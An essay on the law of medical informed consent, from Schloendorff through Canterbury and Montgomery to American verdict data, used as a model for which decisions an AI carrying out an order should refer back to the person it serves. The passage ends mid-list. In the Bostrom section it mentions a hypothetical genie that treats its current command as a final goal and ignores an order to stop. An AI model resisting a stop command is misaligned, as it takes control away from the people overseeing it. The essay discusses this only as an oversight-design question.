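# Medical informed consent as a model for deciding which choices an AI must refer to the person it serves

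## Consent to treatment, and the same problem for an AI given an order

Informed consent is the rule, in law and medical ethics, that a doctor may treat an adult of sound mind only with that person's agreement, and must first explain enough to make the agreement a real choice. Doctors still decide most questions in treatment themselves, and courts have spent more than a century working out which ones doctors must put to the patient. People who build AI systems to carry out instructions face a similar problem, because an instruction settles only a few points and the system must either decide the rest or ask.

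In *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hospital* (1958), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered the case of a man with urinary trouble who had agreed to a bladder examination and a prostate operation. Somebody had to decide whether to operate at all or let him live with the symptoms, whether to reach the prostate through the urethra or by an incision, how much tissue to remove, whether to tie off his sperm ducts and with what thread, and how much risk of infection to accept. The patient had a say in the first of these decisions and in hardly any of the others. The Supreme Court of Kansas recounted in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960) that nobody told him the procedure included tying his sperm ducts, which would make him sterile. There was a medical reason to tie them, since leaving them alone carried a risk of serious infection. The Minnesota judges still wanted a jury to decide whether he had consented,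 because a patient in his position should hear both possibilities and choose between them, though their rule did not extend to the choice of thread.

A procedure involves a great many choices, most of them as small as the choice of thread. The California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957) describes one procedure in unusual detail. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had cramping legs and a suspected block in his aorta, and his surgeon ordered an X-ray study of the vessel. Other doctors carried it out. They chose the needle, the point of entry below the twelfth rib, the contrast agent and the dose. They used 30 cc, although the manufacturer's brochure described 10 to 15 cc as adequate. Several doctors testified that larger doses were customary. When the first films showed a block but not its length, three doctors conferred and injected another 20 cc while Salgo lay asleep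 with the needle still in his back. The next morning he could not move his legs, and the paralysis was permanent.

Current American practice still leaves most such steps to the doctor. Pope (2025) explains in *Informed Consent* that a patient who holds out an arm for a blood sample has agreed to it by doing so, while anything more invasive or risky needs express consent.

### Permission, risks and options

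The law of consent protects a patient's right to decide whether to be touched, to know the risks, and to know the options. A patient can give permission without knowing the risks or the options.

Permission is the oldest part of informed consent. A doctor who treats someone without it commits battery, an intentional wrong, even if the treatment is good. Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder, and her doctors found a lump. By her account, which the doctors disputed, she agreed to an examination under ether and told them not to operate, but they removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene followed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's Court of Appeals classed the wrong as trespass rather than mere negligence, because every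 mentally competent adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He allowed an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon cannot wait for consent. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the doctors were not its servants. The LSU Law Center, in its reference pages on medical law, cautions against reading the modern doctrine into this case, because Cardozo required only permission and imposed no duty to explain anything beyond what the surgeon proposed to do.

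Battery fits badly when a patient agreed to the treatment but nobody mentioned its dangers, because the doctor did have permission. The Supreme Court of Kansas also noted that doctors in these cases nearly always act in relatively good faith and for the patient's benefit, unlike the usual defendant in an assault case. So courts turned to negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and began to treat explanation as part of the care a doctor owes.

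Katz and Holder's *Informed Consent* dates the doctrine's arrival in American case law to *Salgo*. The doctors there admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers of the X-ray study. The trial judge had told the jury that a doctor must disclose all the facts affecting the patient's rights and interests, and every surgical risk. On appeal, Justice Bray thought this too broad. A doctor is liable for withholding facts that the patient needs for an intelligent consent, or for playing down known dangers to win agreement. But reciting every risk, however remote, may frighten an anxious patient out of a very low-risk operation, and the fright itself can make the operation more dangerous. Bray therefore left doctors some discretion over how they discuss risk, provided that they fully disclose the facts necessary to an informed consent. That discretion and the duty of full disclosure are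 in tension, and Bray gave no test for which facts are necessary. The court also threw out the jury's award, mainly for a separate error about when a jury may infer negligence from a bad result.

In *Natanson*, a Kansas court set a test for when a doctor is liable for not disclosing a danger. Irma Natanson had surgery for breast cancer in 1955 and then, as a precaution, radiation from radioactive cobalt, a new treatment at the time. Skin, cartilage and bone broke down in parts of her chest. Her radiologist, Dr. Kline, testified to knowing that the treatment meant "taking a chance", but Natanson and her husband testified that Kline had mentioned no danger. The jury found no negligence in the treatment, but the trial judge had never asked them to consider disclosure, so the Kansas court ordered a new trial. Under its test, skilful treatment would be no defence if Kline had failed to obtain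 informed consent, but Natanson could not recover damages if she had understood the danger anyway, because the silence would then have caused her no harm.

Natanson's lawyers argued that Kline should have disclosed everything affecting her interests. The court took a middle course between silence and exhaustive discussion, requiring a doctor to disclose what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in the same circumstances. This professional standard is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that each person is master of his own body, because it lets doctors' habits determine what patients are entitled to hear. Later courts, beginning most famously with the D.C. Circuit in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), moved towards a patient standard, which requires disclosure of what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant.

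A patient might know every risk of an operation without knowing that they could have a different operation, or none. On rehearing, the Supreme Court of Kansas described Natanson's choice as one between accepting the radiation with its risks and declining it, with the chance that her cancer had already spread. Pathologists had found no sign of spread, so declining was a realistic option, but she could weigh it only if she knew that the radiation was dangerous. The man in the Minnesota case needed to learn that a step he had never heard of was optional. His case was an action for assault, whereas Natanson sued in negligence, so a patient's claim to know the options is not limited to either kind of action. The D.C. Circuit included both options and risks when it described true consent as a choice by someone who can evaluate the available options and the risks of each. According to Pope, American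 authorities now generally expect a patient to understand at least the likely course of the illness without treatment, the treatments that might help and what each involves, usually the clinician's own recommendation, and the uncertainty in all of this.

### An order to an AI

Suppose someone gives an AI system the order "renovate my house for my old age within £80,000". This person is the principal, the person for whom, and on whose instructions, another acts. The AI system that carries out the order is the executor. An executor is superhuman if it is far more capable than any person at the task. An implicit decision is a choice that the executor must make to carry out the order but that the order does not settle.

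The order specifies the house, the rough purpose of the work and the most it may cost. It leaves open whether to plan for stiff knees or a wheelchair in old age, whether to move the bedroom downstairs and which room it should displace, whether to remove the bath, whether the £80,000 includes a reserve for problems found behind the plaster, and where the owner will sleep during the work. Someone must also decide the height of the sockets, the width of the doors, the grade of plywood, the make of the screws and the order in which the trades arrive. One decision also leads to others. A downstairs bathroom needs a drain, and the route of the drain may determine whether the pear tree survives. Even without padding the list, there are hundreds of decisions to make.

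The usual vocabulary for systems that take orders comes from chapter 10 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. The executor with the house is a genie. Bostrom argues that the two differ less than they seem to, so having a genie may not keep the owner in charge.

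A very powerful genie that followed the words of a command rather than the intention behind them could be lethal on first use, so its builders would want it to look for a charitable and reasonable reading. Bostrom's ideal is a "super-butler". But a genie that reads intentions this well could often predict the next command, and then making it wait gains little. Builders could also give a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate, the goal of obeying the spirit of the commands people would have given to a genie. It would behave much like a genie, and it could ask them questions whenever an answer would help. Bostrom puts little faith in the power to order a genie to stop. That works when the failure is benign, but a genie that had acquired the execution of its current command as a final goal would ignore the order. Either design could preview the likely results and ask for confirmation. Bostrom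 thinks the real difference lies in the safety precautions each design permits. Designers can at least try to limit the scope of a genie's ambitions, but they can't do this with a sovereign because its mandate is open-ended.

If Bostrom is right, we learn little about how much the executor will decide by calling it a genie. Having to wait for the next command restrains it only after the house is finished. During construction, a charitable reading of "for my old age" gives it something close to a sovereign's mandate over the rooms where the owner may spend the next twenty years. How far she remains in charge depends on which implicit decisions the executor refers back to her.

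### Asking about nothing and asking about everything

Whoever carries out an order could avoid the difficulty by never asking. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the classic illustration of what might then go wrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies, by any physically possible path. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user specifies that she should get further from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If the user adds a clause against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user could go on adding clauses indefinitely, because the user also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things the wish left out. Yudkowsky concludes that such a device is safe only if it applies all of the user's own criteria of judgement,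 and that the user would then not need to make a wish.

In a May 2024 preface, Yudkowsky says that the story is about how much information human values contain, and that the device in it is not an AI. He rejects the common reading of the story as a prediction that advanced AI will misunderstand what humans want. The story therefore gives no reason to expect a capable executor to blow up the house, but it does show how little of what a principal cares about gets into an order. The executor has to work out the rest from what it knows of people generally or what it can learn about this principal.

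One could reply that an AI that predicts a person's answers well enough doesn't need to ask. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defends a version of this view in the discussion beneath *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. He imagines a genie that behaves safely when it consults a human, and a copy that consults only occasionally and otherwise acts on the answer it predicts. Christiano argues that the copy will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or the original would have failed too, and that most wrong predictions would be regrettable rather than disastrous. Yudkowsky answers that a system that adequately predicts what humans want may be much harder to build than a cautious one that limits its side effects and reports the large ones for checking.

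Their dispute about catastrophe remains unresolved. Who is right matters less for the house, because the errors the owner has to live with are regrettable rather than catastrophic. An executor may know that most people her age would replace the bath with a walk-in shower and still not know whether she would. When people are about evenly divided, knowing what people in general prefer predicts her choice no better than a coin toss.

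Asking about everything fails sooner. If the renovation involves 400 implicit decisions and the owner takes five minutes over each, she will spend more than 33 hours answering questions, many of them trivial. In *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace adds that someone must be present to consent, that work slows to the pace of that person's understanding, and that closely supervised systems may be unable to compete with more autonomous ones. Christiano, in the Arbital discussion, expects human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision to quickly become impractical. A person may need an AI's help to answer a hard question, and if that AI must also refer its decisions to a person, the demand for human attention can grow exponentially.

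The system could not ask an owner about everything even if she had unlimited patience, because every question leaves some details out. A request to approve a bathroom plan, for example, might not mention the pear tree. Grace makes this point about previews of the future, which are too large and complicated to show whole, so the system has to summarise them and direct the person's attention to the details that might matter. This helps when the system suspects that some feature would bother her, but it does little when the system is wrong about her values and does not know where.

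The executor therefore needs a rule for which implicit decisions to refer to the principal and which fall within its professional discretion, the set of choices an expert may settle without asking. Arbital lists this among the open problems for AI systems of this kind, under the heading of querying the user. It names two of the difficulties, which are deciding what to ask first and asking without manipulating the person who answers. The article also says that a system must recognise that a situation is ambiguous before it can check with its user. An executor that has never thought of the drain as a decision about the tree will not ask about the tree.

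## Who decides what patients are told: from the doctor's standard to the patient's

*Natanson* made a doctor's duty to disclose depend on what a reasonable practitioner would disclose. Jurors don't know what practitioners disclose, so under this professional standard, a patient who sued over an undisclosed risk needed a medical witness to testify that doctors customarily mention it. If the patient had no such witness, a judge could end the claim before the jury considered it. Otherwise, the jury decided whether the custom existed and whether the defendant had departed from it, but it could not decide that doctors customarily told patients too little. In 1972, the D.C. Circuit found that most American courts worked this way, although some referred to good medical practice, some to the reasonable practitioner and some to custom in the local community.

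English judges adopted a version of the doctor's standard, from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), that protected doctors further. *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), published by MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes the case. John Bolam, a car salesman with long-standing depression, entered a London psychiatric hospital in 1954 and signed a consent form for electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to induce a seizure. The doctors gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain him, though a nurse stood on each side in case he fell off the couch. During the second session, the seizure drove the heads of both thigh bones through the sockets of his pelvis. Bolam complained, among other things, that the doctor had not warned him of the risk of fractures, although six earlier patients at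 the hospital had suffered them.

The expert witnesses disagreed. One always warned patients of the hazards. Several thought it unnecessary to mention fractures, and one said that the full details might drive a patient away. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if others disagree with it. The jury found for the hospital.

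Under this Bolam test, disagreement among experts helps the doctor. A patient can call any number of doctors to testify that they would have given the warning and still lose if a respectable minority would not have. If the whole profession keeps quiet about a risk, no doctor can be negligent for doing so. In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed judges to disregard a body of medical opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, but judges still begin with what doctors do.

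### Canterbury v. Spence

Jerry Canterbury was 19 and a clerk-typist at the FBI when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades in December 1958. The neurosurgeon William Spence suspected a ruptured disc and told him he would need a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what the operation involved. His mother, a widow living in West Virginia, asked Spence by telephone whether the operation was serious, and Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The day after the surgery, staff left Canterbury to urinate without help, and he fell from his hospital bed. A few hours later he could not move his legs. A second operation restored some control of his muscles, but at the trial nine years later he still needed crutches and was incontinent.

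Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1% of laminectomies, even without a fall or other injury. He called this a very slight possibility and thought mentioning it was bad practice, because patients might refuse surgery they needed or react so badly that the operation could not succeed. Nobody established what had paralysed Canterbury. Spence blamed a spinal cord condition that predated the operation, but the fall and over-tight stitches were also possible causes.

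Canterbury had offered no evidence of what surgeons customarily told their patients, and under the majority rule that would have defeated his claim about disclosure. The trial judge ended the whole case without sending it to the jury, but the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. Judge Robinson, who wrote the opinion, agreed that a doctor may be liable for departing from a custom of disclosure, but concluded that a patient may have a claim even where doctors have no such custom.

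One of his reasons was that the custom might not exist. If surgeons had never agreed on how to discuss risk, a court might mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of staying silent, and witnesses might present their own opinions as the custom of the profession. The disagreement among experts in *Bolam* supports his point, as does later research. Weinmeyer (2014), in *Lack of Standardized Informed Consent Practices and Medical Malpractice*, cites a finding that doctors often disagree about what and how much to disclose, even within the same specialty and region.

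Robinson also pointed out that patients vary so much that only a particular patient's circumstances can justify leaving a risk out, so a general practice of leaving it out has no justification. This argument works well against Spence, who gave no reason specific to Canterbury, but less well against a profession whose custom is to judge each patient separately. English neurosurgeons would describe their own practice that way in a later case.

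His third objection is that if medical practice sets the limits of disclosure, the doctor alone decides what the patient learns, which weakens the patient's right to choose. This would be true even if doctors were conscientious and all disclosed the same things. Spence kept quiet partly because patients might refuse the operation, which they were entitled to do.

Robinson's last objection was that deciding what to disclose is often not a medical judgment. Negligence law requires ordinary care of everyone, and it holds professionals to the special standard of their profession only where they use their special knowledge. A surgeon's knowledge is needed to estimate the chance of paralysis, but not to say whether a 1% chance would matter to a young man with back pain. Under Robinson's approach, experts would normally have to explain at trial the risks of the treatment, what would happen without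 it, and what had caused the injury. Ordinary witnesses could testify that the doctor had said nothing and that the patient had not known. Jurors could decide without expert help whether a risk was material to the patient's decision.

The same division applies to the house renovation. A drainage expert can tell the owner that the new drain will cut through the pear tree's roots, but has no special knowledge of how much she would mind losing the tree.

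Robinson also refused to make patients ask for the information. The defendants in *Bolam* had a practice of saying very little and waiting for questions. Robinson wrote that a patient may be confused, overawed, frightened or ashamed to ask, and that few patients could identify the right questions unless somebody had first explained the treatment. Similarly, the homeowner wouldn't know to ask about the tree if nobody had told her that the drain goes near it.

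The court replaced custom with the patient standard. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a risk was material to the patient's decision, the jury would decide.

### Sidaway: the English judges consider the American rule

Thirteen years later the House of Lords, in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), had to decide whether to follow Robinson. In 1974 the neurosurgeon Murray Falconer had operated on Mrs Sidaway's neck to relieve persistent pain, working within three millimetres of her spinal cord. The operation left her partly paralysed. Experts put the combined risk of damage to a nerve root or the spinal cord at 1 to 2%, and the risk to the cord alone at less than 1%. Falconer had died before the trial. The judge inferred, mainly from Falconer's usual practice, that he had mentioned the risk to the nerve root but not the risk to the cord, and had not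 told her that the operation was optional.

Her own expert witness would have warned her that her legs might be weaker afterwards. But he agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would not have mentioned the danger to her spinal cord, and under the Bolam test that defeated her claim. All five judges dismissed her appeal, though they disagreed about the law.

Lord Diplock thought that a doctor owes a patient a single duty of care, covering diagnosis, treatment and advice, and that the Bolam test governs all of it. He had a good argument for applying the test to treatment, which was that doctors would be afraid to try better methods if only long-established ones were legally safe. He extended the test to advice because he thought that mentioning a risk, if it had any effect, could only deter the patient from treatment the doctor believed was in the patient's interest. He therefore saw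 choosing which risks to mention as part of the doctor's skill. He suspected that judges felt otherwise because they were highly educated and would want full information about their own bodies. He thought a patient who felt the same could ask, and the doctor would answer.

Diplock was wrong about the effect of a warning. A patient who hears of a risk may refuse treatment, but may also seek a second opinion, as Lord Bridge observed in the same case, or go ahead, prepared for a bad result. Deterring a patient from treatment does harm only if accepting the treatment was the right choice for that patient, which is the point in dispute.

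Lord Bridge, with whom Lord Keith agreed, saw the logical force of *Canterbury* but called it impractical. He argued that a doctor cannot educate a patient to the doctor's own level, and that a patient may give a remote risk too much weight merely because the doctor volunteered it. He also thought it unrealistic to deprive courts of medical evidence about whether a doctor should have disclosed a risk, and he found the test of what a reasonable person would consider significant so imprecise that it would make the results of lawsuits unpredictable. Bridge still accepted that a judge might find that a risk so obviously needed disclosing that no prudent doctor would have omitted it, even if no expert criticized the doctor for doing so. His example was an operation with a 10% risk of causing a stroke.

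Lord Templeman distinguished general dangers from special ones that a patient would need to hear about separately, and he left the court to decide whether the doctor had said enough. But he thought a general explanation of an operation so close to the spinal cord should have alerted Mrs Sidaway to the danger, and that she could have asked for more information.

Lord Scarman's speech is usually treated as a dissent, although he too would have dismissed the appeal. He accepted the Bolam test for diagnosis and treatment, but for warnings he began with the patient's right to decide whether to accept treatment, which he thought could be seen as a basic human right. A patient may decide for non-medical reasons, such as family, work or other responsibilities. The doctor may know little about these, and so cannot determine what the patient needs to know by medical judgment alone. Scarman concluded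 that a doctor's duty of care includes respecting the patient's right to decide, and that the court must determine whether the doctor fulfilled that duty.

He supported this by considering what remedies a patient like Mrs Sidaway would otherwise have. She could not sue for trespass, because she had agreed to the operation. She might have no claim in contract, since much medical treatment takes place without one. Under the Bolam test she could win in negligence only by proving that no respected body of doctors favoured silence. She might therefore lose the chance to make an informed decision, suffer an injury she had not been warned about, and have no remedy.

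Scarman still wanted medical evidence about how likely and how serious an injury was. On the evidence before him, he could not find that Mrs Sidaway had proved the risk to be material, so she would have lost even under the patient standard.

### How the patient standard spread, and where legislatures reversed it

*Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) traces the reasonable patient standard to *Canterbury* and to *Cobbs v. Grant*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in the same year. The Supreme Court of Canada endorsed the approach in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980). The surgeon in that case had recommended an operation to prevent a stroke, although he knew or should have known that it carried a 10% chance of causing one and a 4% chance of killing the patient. Chief Justice Laskin warned that if experts determined which risks were material, they would decide both the scope of the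 doctor's duty and whether the doctor had breached it. The High Court of Australia rejected the professional standard for warnings in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) lists Ireland, Malaysia and New Zealand among the other countries whose courts chose a patient standard.

English courts moved more slowly. After *Sidaway*, the Court of Appeal at first read the decision as favourably to doctors as possible. The legal scholar Michael Jones counted 30 English cases involving informed consent between 1984 and 1994, and patients succeeded in seven. In 1994 a judge found a surgeon negligent for failing to mention a risk of impotence. In *Pearce v. United Bristol Healthcare NHS Trust* (1999), the Court of Appeal referred to risks that would affect a reasonable patient's judgment. The UK Supreme Court departed from *Sidaway*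 in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about a risk in childbirth, and adopted a patient standard close to Scarman's. The judges also criticised the reliance on patients' questions, because the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. Foster (2015), in *The last word on consent?*, called the decision the "belated obituary" of medical paternalism, which he thought had died some time before.

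Many American states never adopted the patient standard, and some legislatures tried to stop courts from adopting it by writing the professional standard into statute. Studdert and colleagues found that legislatures did this particularly after the malpractice insurance crises of the mid-1970s and mid-1980s, presumably to reduce the number and cost of lawsuits. New York, where Judge Cardozo wrote of the right to decide what happens to one's own body, has a professional standard by statute. Kansas has kept the rule from *Natanson*.

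Studdert and colleagues' state-by-state table, which covers the law through 2002, lists 25 states and the District of Columbia with a patient standard, 23 states with a professional one, and two, Colorado and Georgia, with a mix. Weinmeyer's figure of 23 states and the District for the patient standard is hardly more recent, since it comes from a 2006 article. In 2013 Wisconsin's legislature replaced a patient standard with a "reasonable physician standard", which a defence lawyer writing in MDedge welcomed as more predictable. Texas may also have moved to a professional standard, under a 2003 statute that Studdert and colleagues thought could be read that way. If no other state has changed, each standard now applies in 24 states, or, if Texas did move, the patient standard applies in 23 and the professional one in 25. Hall (2024), who is helping to draft a restatement of American law that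 covers informed consent, still describes the courts as divided on key issues.

Singapore changed its rule twice in a few years. Its courts applied the professional standard to medical advice until 2017, when the Court of Appeal in *Hii Chii Kok v. Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* adopted a test based on what the patient would want to know. Parliament amended the Civil Law Act in 2020, and since July 2022 a doctor has met the standard by giving advice in a way that a respectable body of medical opinion accepts as reasonable. The amendment only partly restored the old rule, because that body of opinion must take account of what a patient in those circumstances would reasonably need to know, and a court may disregard it if it is illogical.

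Even in Britain, the professional standard has regained some of its influence. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court used it to determine which alternative treatments are reasonable. *Back to the future* (Heywood and Miola, 2025) calls this a wrong turn.

### What difference the standard makes to verdicts

The split among American states let Studdert and colleagues test whether the choice of standard changes who wins. They searched summaries of court decisions from 1985 to 2002 for the term "informed consent" and found 2,783 reports. More than half came from California, so they took a random sample of 200 of those and kept all the reports from other states. They removed duplicates, cases with no claim of inadequate consent, and cases in which a claim of careless treatment made it impossible to tell why the jury reached its verdict. That left 714 verdicts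 from 25 states, 13 with a patient standard and 12 with a professional one. In 555 of these cases, patients complained that nobody had disclosed a risk of surgery, while only 11 involved an outright failure to obtain consent.

Four surgeons estimated how likely the injury had been in each of those 555 cases and how serious it was. The researchers also collected malpractice verdicts unrelated to consent from the same states, to check whether juries in some states simply favoured patients.

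| Type of case | Patients won, patient-standard states | Patients won, professional-standard states |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed surgical risk | 27% | 17% |
| Other medical malpractice | 36% | 37% |

The odds of a verdict for the patient were 2.15 times as high under the patient standard as under the doctor's standard (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 3.50), after adjustment for the likelihood and severity of the injury, the patient's age and sex, the year, the state's record in other malpractice cases, and whether the two sides disputed what the doctor had said. Measured as a chance rather than as odds, and without adjustment, a patient's likelihood of winning was about 1.6 times as high.

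This is good evidence that the two standards lead to different verdicts. If friendlier juries explained why patients won more often, the difference should have appeared in other malpractice cases too, and it did not. The data are incomplete, however, because verdicts resolve only about 5 to 15% of malpractice claims and the publishers of the summaries miss some of those. Lawyers may also bring weaker cases to trial where the standard favours patients, though the surgeons' ratings showed similar levels of risk in both groups of states. Those ratings were rough, since when a second surgeon reviewed a sample of the cases, the two gave the same risk score only 42% of the time.

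The researchers suggest that the gap may reflect a difference between what doctors usually disclose and what patients expect to hear. That is plausible, but the jurors already knew the patient had been injured, so they may have overestimated how much the patient would have wanted to know beforehand.

The study did not measure whether patient-standard states have more lawsuits, or whether doctors there tell their patients more. *The Limits of Litigation* (Mackley, Cox and Fritz, 2026) uses interviews to examine how far case law can bring patients' rights into medical practice, and emphasises its limits. A change of standard may therefore have more effect in court than in consultations.

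### The case against the patient standard

Critics worried early on that the patient standard would make doctors pay for accidents that were nobody's fault. Meisel (1977) explains in *The Expansion of Liability for Medical Accidents* that some treatments injure a fixed proportion of patients however skilfully doctors perform them. Thyroid surgery, for example, damaged the nerves to the voice box in about 2% of cases. A patient injured despite skilful surgery cannot complain about the operation itself, but can complain that nobody mentioned the risk. Meisel thought that courts were using informed consent to compensate such patients, and that the doctrine had come close to strict liability, under which a defendant pays without being at fault. He considered this fairer to injured patients but a threat to the doctrine's other functions.

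In the verdicts that Studdert and colleagues collected, patients lost 73% of the cases about surgical risk even under the patient standard, and they did worse in those cases than in other malpractice cases. These verdicts do not look like strict liability, but they do not cover settlements, where doctors and insurers may have paid to avoid a trial.

Bridge's complaint about unpredictability has lasted longer. The lawyer in MDedge makes a version of it, arguing that under a patient standard the injured person needs no medical expert on what the doctor should have disclosed, and can simply tell the jury that a reasonable patient would want an exhaustive discussion of every possible diagnosis. Robinson had conceded that no bright line separates significant risks from insignificant ones. But the professional standard is not very predictable either if doctors disagree about what to disclose. Juries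 also seem to respond to the size of the risk. Across both groups of states, patients won 43% of cases when the surgeons put the chance of injury at 1 in 10, falling steadily to 10% of cases at 1 in 5,000.

Other critics object to the standard's assumptions about patients. Purshouse (2026), in *The Montgomery mistake*, describes the 2015 decision as the high point of a movement to protect patients' autonomy ever more strongly, which appeared to continue "until very recently". Purshouse also notes that the judges left unclear what makes an alternative treatment reasonable, and had earlier observed that judges in consent cases treat patients as capable adults responsible for their own choices, while judges in other medical negligence cases continue to stress how vulnerable patients are. If patients are that vulnerable, more information may give them responsibility without giving them much control.

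Montgomery and Montgomery (2016), who happen to share the claimant's surname, call the decision "deeply troubling" in *Montgomery on informed consent*. They argue that the court could uphold the principle of autonomy only by ignoring what this patient had chosen and what she was like, and replacing her with a stereotype.

Heywood and Miola (2017), in *The Changing Face of Pre-Operative Medical Disclosure*, defend the ruling as continuing a change in the law that had been under way for years. English judges had first left disclosure to doctors, then began to supervise them, and then, from *Pearce* onwards, asked what a reasonable patient would want to know. This is a fair account of the English cases, but it makes the change sound more settled than it was. Two Scottish courts had rejected Mrs Montgomery's claim under the old rule, and one of them expressly refused to accept that the law had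 changed.

Their article also describes a case that bears on the charge of stereotyping. In *FM v. Ipswich Hospital NHS Trust* (2015), decided shortly after *Montgomery*, the hospital argued that most women would not have chosen a caesarean section if they had known of the risk. The judge found that this mother would have chosen one, because of her traumatic first delivery and what she should have learned about her second. Heywood and Miola doubt how much of this reasoning came from *Montgomery*, but the case does show that a court can consider the individual patient when it has the evidence to do so.

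It is harder for a doctor to do the same in advance. Weinmeyer reports that patients often disagree about which risks of the same treatment are material, and that doctors are poor at predicting what their patients prefer. Both findings are fair objections to the patient standard, because it asks doctors to judge what matters to other people. But a doctor who follows professional custom is no better at predicting what the patient would want to know, and the custom may give the doctor no reason to find out.

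## The test of materiality: which risks must be disclosed

A doctor who follows the patient standard has to predict which risks a patient would find significant. The D.C. Circuit called these risks material in *Canterbury*, the case of the young man who lost the use of his legs after back surgery. It held that a risk is material if it would probably seem significant to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment in the patient's position, so far as the doctor knows or ought to know what that position is.

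Each part of the definition affects how much the doctor has to say. A reasonable person is neither unusually anxious nor unusually brave, but the definition puts this person in the patient's position. Damage to the nerves of the voice box would trouble most people, but it would trouble a singer far more. Doctors are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew, so they can't avoid the duty by never asking what a patient does for a living. They should also mention a risk that a patient would consider significant, even if the patient would still go ahead with the treatment. The definition covers clusters of risks too, since several risks that seem negligible individually may together matter to a reasonable person.

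### Why the court chose a reasonable person

Some earlier courts had called for "full" disclosure. Judge Robinson did not take the word literally, because doctors cannot realistically discuss every risk, however remote, and patients generally don't need them to. He suspected that the earlier courts had not meant it literally either, though they had never explained how much disclosure they did require.

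Robinson was more sympathetic to a test based on the individual patient's own views, and conceded that the best rule for patients would require doctors to disclose whatever the particular patient would consider significant. But he objected that a doctor could hardly know this, and that liability for negligence depends on what a person could foresee. A doctor can judge from training and experience how an average patient is likely to react, and can learn about the particular patient's background and condition. Robinson thought it unfair to hold doctors liable for failing to guess the rest.

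Robinson had a similar worry about causation. A patient can recover damages only if disclosure would have led them to decline the treatment. Patients who testify that they would have refused are guessing, and their injury may have made them bitter. Robinson therefore told juries to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. The patient's testimony would count as evidence but would not dominate.

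Seven years later the Supreme Court of Oklahoma went further in the patient's favour. Norma Jo Scott had a hysterectomy for fibroid tumours, and afterwards urine leaked through an opening between her bladder and vagina, which took three more operations to repair. She claimed that her surgeon had not told her of the risks or the alternatives, and that she would have refused if he had. Justice Doolin (1979), in *Scott v. Bradford*, wrote that a risk is material if it would be likely to affect the patient's decision, with no mention of a reasonable person. He also removed the prudent person from the test of causation. Robinson's rule gives no remedy to a patient who would have refused an operation that most sensible people would accept, although the purpose of disclosure was to let her make that choice. Doolin wanted the jury to decide whether it believed that she would have refused.

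Doolin's answer to the worry about hindsight was that careful doctors can protect themselves by informing every patient adequately, so that the question of causation never arises. But under his own definition, what is adequate depends on what would have affected this patient, which the doctor may have had no way to discover. Four of the nine judges preferred Robinson's test. Scott herself lost, because the court found the instructions to her jury sufficient and applied its new rule only to later cases. The Oklahoma Supreme Court was still relying on *Scott* more than three decades later, in *Allen v Harrison* (2016).

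A court can judge disclosure by what the doctor could have foreseen and causation by what this particular patient would have done. The UK Supreme Court did both in *Montgomery*. That seems the better arrangement, since it holds doctors only to what they could find out and still takes account of what an unusual patient would have chosen.

### What makes a risk significant

Robinson started with how likely the injury is and how bad it would be, and observed that even a very small chance of death or serious disablement may be significant. He also compared the possible injury with the benefit of the treatment and with the illness. Canterbury had gone to the doctor with back pain, and a 1% chance of paralysis is a lot to accept for pain relief, though it might barely trouble a patient who would otherwise die.

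Patients may also judge a risk against a different baseline than their doctors do. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) discuss *Wyatt v Curtis* (2003), which concerned a risk of around 1% that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage in the baby. Lord Justice Sedley observed that a doctor might consider this risk insubstantial, while the mother might notice that the infection had doubled, or at least raised, the background risk of a catastrophe.

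The alternatives matter because a danger may be worth accepting only if nothing safer works. Lady Hale made this point in *Montgomery*, where she wrote that most medical decisions are not a matter of yes or no. What the patient already knows also matters. Robinson saw no duty to mention infection, even though it can be a grave risk of surgery, because people of average sophistication know that any operation carries it. A doctor also does not have to repeat a danger that the patient has already discovered.

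The English Court of Appeal put most of these considerations into a list in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018). Hamblen and Burrows (2023), in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, repeat it:

- the odds of the risk materialising
- the nature of the risk
- the effect that the injury would have on the patient's life
- how important the benefits of the treatment are to the patient
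- the alternatives, and the risks that come with them

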